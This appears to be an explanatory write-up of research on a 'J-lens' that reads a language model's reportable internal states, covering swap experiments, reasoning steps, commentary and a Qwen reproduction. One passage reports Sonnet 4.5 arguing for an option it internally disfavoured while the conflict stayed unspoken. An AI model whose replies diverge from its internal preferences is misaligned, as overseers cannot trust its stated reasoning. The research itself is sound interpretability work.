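The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than there are numbers in the residual stream, so some combination of them can reproduce almost any activation. A definition that allowed every combination would include everything. The team therefore defined the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens vectors can build:

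Σ cᵢ·vᵢ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

k is usually 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match such a sum can give, and the rest lies outside the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors typically improve the match more than random directions would. Together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explain.

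Related words tend to be active together, so 25 active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared among the lens's top 25 anywhere in the band, and only one or two at a single layer.

### Where the band begins and ends

The team measured the lens's behaviour at 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5. Several measures changed at roughly the same two depths.

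| Measure | Below about 38% | About 38% to 92% | Above about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the J-lens vectors relate to one another | Similar across these layers | Similar across these layers, but different from those below | Different again |
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next word | Almost never | Slowly rising | Rises steeply |
| How strongly the lens favours a few words | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
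| How long the same word stays on top across nearby tokens | Little longer than chance | Well above chance | Falls back toward chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the vectors use | Small | Large | Larger still |

The measures suggest that the lowest layers contain almost nothing the lens can read, the middle layers hold ideas that persist over several tokens, and the last layers prepare the next word.

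The band's exact boundaries are less certain. With 25 layers sampled, neighbouring measurements are about four percentage points of depth apart, and the team warns that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are. They chose the upper boundary by inspecting the measures, without an independent definition of where the model begins preparing the next word. Some next-word predictions also appear within the band.

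A bigger problem with the lower boundary is that all of these measures come from the lens, so an empty readout could mean either that the lower layers hold nothing the model could put into words or that the lens fails there.

#### Ambiguous inputs

To look for a change at the same depth without the lens, the team gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the starting vector of the country's name with a blend of two:

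blend = (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the starting vectors for countries A and B, and α sets the mixture. At each layer, the team measured how far the resulting activation lay along the line from the activation for pure B to the one for pure A:

share = (h_α − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, it rose smoothly with α in the lower layers. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as α changed, as if the model had settled on one country. At about the same depth, one of the two country names began to rank high in the J-lens, even for the most ambiguous blends.

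This is good evidence that something in the model changes around the lower boundary, but the change is gradual. The range of α over which the share goes from 10% to 90% narrows steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth, so much of the settling happens below the band. The experiment shows only that the lower layers' handling of a country's name is less settled, not that those layers have no content the model could express.

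### Which part of a concept reaches the answer

To test whether the J-space determines what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens returned "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". They then exchanged the model's chosen word for another by swapping the amounts of their two J-lens vectors:

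h ← h + V·(swapped c − c), where c = V⁺·h

V holds the two vectors side by side, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c gives the amount of each vector in the activation. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. After the swap from "Soccer" to "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

The method partly guarantees this result, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The team therefore tested whether other parts of a concept's representation could also change the answer. They made concept vectors in nearly the same way as Lindsey did for concept injection, then split each into a J-space part built from 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance.

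They repeated the swap with each part, rescaled to the same size. The new word always came from outside the model's ten likeliest answers.

| What the team swapped | Trials with the new word in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the remaining 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the team held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values in every layer, so that later layers couldn't add the concept back, the remainder had no effect. The team also tried this split in a version of the injection test, where the model had to name an added thought. The J-space part worked almost as well as pure J-lens vectors, but the remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

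The split somewhat favours the J-space part, because it puts the directions that most affect words there. The other part holds over 90% of the variance, so its small contribution was less predictable. Reaching the top five is also a lenient standard, since the new word need not be the answer the model gives.

#### How the content gets to the answer

In the injection test, attention has to carry the added concept from the user's message to the reply. The team selected the 1% of attention heads in the band that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and with the least mixing between them. Most of these heads were in the lower half of the band.

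Switching these heads off reduced the rate at which the model named the injected concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. Removing the selected heads had little effect on ordinary text, changing the model's top next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

#### Different roles within the band

The lower and upper parts of the band have different functions. In one test, the model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Across 63 items of this kind, the team removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept at two depths.

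Removing the concept's representation at 75% to 92% of the depth made the model less likely to say the concept under both instructions. Removing it at 38% to 54% left the model able to name the concept but about five times as likely to do so when told not to. The lower part of the band seems to hold information the model needs to avoid a word, while the upper part seems closer to the decision to say it.

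### Unstated steps in reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space holds more than words the model is about to output, using questions with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens returned "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

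The vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. The team checked this by swapping either the middle step or the answer at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 percentage points of the model's depth, so it seems to change a result that later layers still have to use.

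The researchers also represented the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Swapping the J-space part of these averages changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, but on only 6% when they kept the concept's J-space content fixed. The remainder therefore carries usable information about the middle step, but most of its effect on the answer passes through the J-space.

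Some results reach the J-space late. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the lens at about 71% of the depth and "42" about eight points later. The answer, "49", reached the top only in the final layers. Changing each value in the activations had the most effect at about the depth where it appeared in the lens. A state's place in the band therefore depends on both what kind of state it is and how many steps it takes to compute.

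### Information the model uses without naming it

The experiment with the Spanish passage is the clearest example of a state affecting some answers but not others. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 the passage, which didn't name its language, and then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens.

| Task | Original result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
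| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after a French sentence was added | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap on almost every trial, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in all five tasks, so its appearance doesn't show that the model is using it for a given task.

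The swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model could still copy the language from the passage when continuing the text. It could also have used the passage when naming the language, but its answer followed the swapped word instead. The model seems to draw on the same fact by different routes in the two kinds of task.

#### The length of a line

In the second experiment, information about line length appeared in the J-space only when a question required it. The model read text broken into lines of similar length. When it continued the text, it started new lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt.

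When the team asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the lens now returned numbers at 20 positions. Swapping every count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the lens returned numbers at even more positions, although the model didn't have to write a number. The same swap changed that answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across 11 passages.

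The swap also left the line breaks unchanged when the model merely continued the text, but this is weak evidence because the J-space held hardly any numbers to swap. The stronger evidence is that the model used the count while the lens showed no sign of it. In the Spanish experiment the word was present, so the swap had something to change, and the two experiments make up for each other's weaknesses.

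These results suggest that whether a state is reportable depends on the question as well as the state. Someone who applied the lens while the model was continuing the text would conclude that the model had no count it could express. Asking about the count brings it into a form the model can express, but Gurnee and colleagues have not identified how.

#### A probe and the lens on the same text

The team also compared the J-space with a linear probe. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They measured how strongly the lens returned "python", and applied a probe for Python code after removing the probe's J-space part. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

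The instruction raised the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by at most about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations but sometimes barely affected the lens. For example, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

So a probe can detect a property that is absent from the J-space, and the J-space can represent a property that the text doesn't have. A probe trained on real text could therefore disagree with a report drawn from the J-space even if both are interpreted correctly, because they would be measuring different things.

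#### In the J-space but not in the reply

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, states that Claude will say what is in its J-space if asked what it is thinking about. The experiments show only that the J-space strongly influences answers about a chosen or injected concept, not that Claude can list the J-space's contents on request.

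The model also often leaves this content unspoken. In some cases, Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one of two options but started its reply with the other. Right after this forced choice, "BUT" ranked high in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the option it had not preferred. Nobody asked it whether it objected, so the test doesn't show whether it could have reported the conflict.

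### What the lens can miss

Because the lens is limited to single tokens, it showed the idea of blackmail as "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. A "template lens" was meant to get around this. It uses passages written to lead up to a given word and averages the model's activations just before the word would appear. It returned "blackmail" and worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes returned the final answer too early.

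A concept can also have a one-token name and still be hard to read or change. In one test, the team swapped one concept for another in questions that asked for different facts about the concept. The new answer ranked first on 42 of 48 trials for countries, but never for numbers. The model may do this arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for their names. The failed swaps fit either explanation, so they are weak evidence that a state isn't reportable.

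The lowest layers raise the same difficulty. Jₗ replaces everything above layer l with a single linear step, and this approximation is likely to be worst where the most layers remain. These layers might hold content that the model could express but that an average linear effect can't capture. Finding it would require a different method, such as injecting well-made vectors at those layers and asking the model about them.

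The J-space is defined by its connection to speech, which limits what it can show about self-report. The best evidence that it does more than prepare words comes from the reasoning tests, where changing a word the model never says changes another word in its output. The lens also lists active words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model had connected them.

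### Replies from neuroscience and philosophy

The paper borrows its main idea from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in the brain when a limited shared system makes it available to many specialised processes. Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they see many parallels, including limited capacity and the split between flexible and routine tasks.

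Dehaene and Naccache had more doubts about "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters the brain's workspace. In their first draft, they asked for a test with inputs of graded strength. The Anthropic team later added an experiment with ambiguous inputs, which partly meets this request. To go further, Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model an image at different levels of contrast. If the parallel holds, the J-space should respond suddenly above some threshold, while lower layers should respond in proportion to the contrast.

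They also suggest testing whether the J-space encodes a model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge, which would be especially useful for self-report. In Gemma 3 27B, a judgment stored about 40% of the way through the layers shapes the confidence rating, but nobody has shown whether it is stored in a form like that of the J-space. A direct test would be to split the confidence direction into a J-space part and a remainder, then see which changes the rating.

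Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, question how unified the J-space is (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They accept that some of Claude's representations are available for both reasoning and report, but suggest that these might be separate representations, each useful for its own reasons, with no shared system behind them. The lens could group them only because it selects any direction with a broad effect on future words.

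Switching off the attention heads that carry J-space content affected reports of many concepts, which is some evidence for a shared system. The four authors find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads were chosen by average scores and might carry only parts of the J-space. If there is no shared system, the band from 38% to 92% of the model's depth would be a range where many reportable states happen to lie, and a new kind of state could be reportable at a different depth.

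### A partial reproduction in Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They built its lens from only 25 texts. Nanda's account in the external commentary describes mixed results:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Bands of similar layers | Present but less clean, with the middle apparently made of two or three overlapping bands |
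| Swapping the word the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping middle steps in multilingual questions | Reproduced |
| Swapping the middle step of factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda says the failures may come from mistakes in the reproduction or from a weaker model. The result for factual questions is harder to interpret because, if the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping the country could change the capital directly, without a middle step. In Claude, the 17-point difference in depth counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to show whether there was a middle step.

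The basic pattern therefore seems to extend beyond Claude, but the exact boundaries may not. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can measure where the band lies in the models used for injection experiments. They could then directly compare the layers where a model's content is readable as words with the layers where it best reports an injected concept.

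The Qwen experiments also show how much the lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including ones that mean "what does this mean". Tokens with that meaning ranked high in the lens's output when the model read puns, lines of poetry and other text whose purpose was unclear. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar states. The lens would miss those states, even if the model could describe its uncertainty in a sentence.
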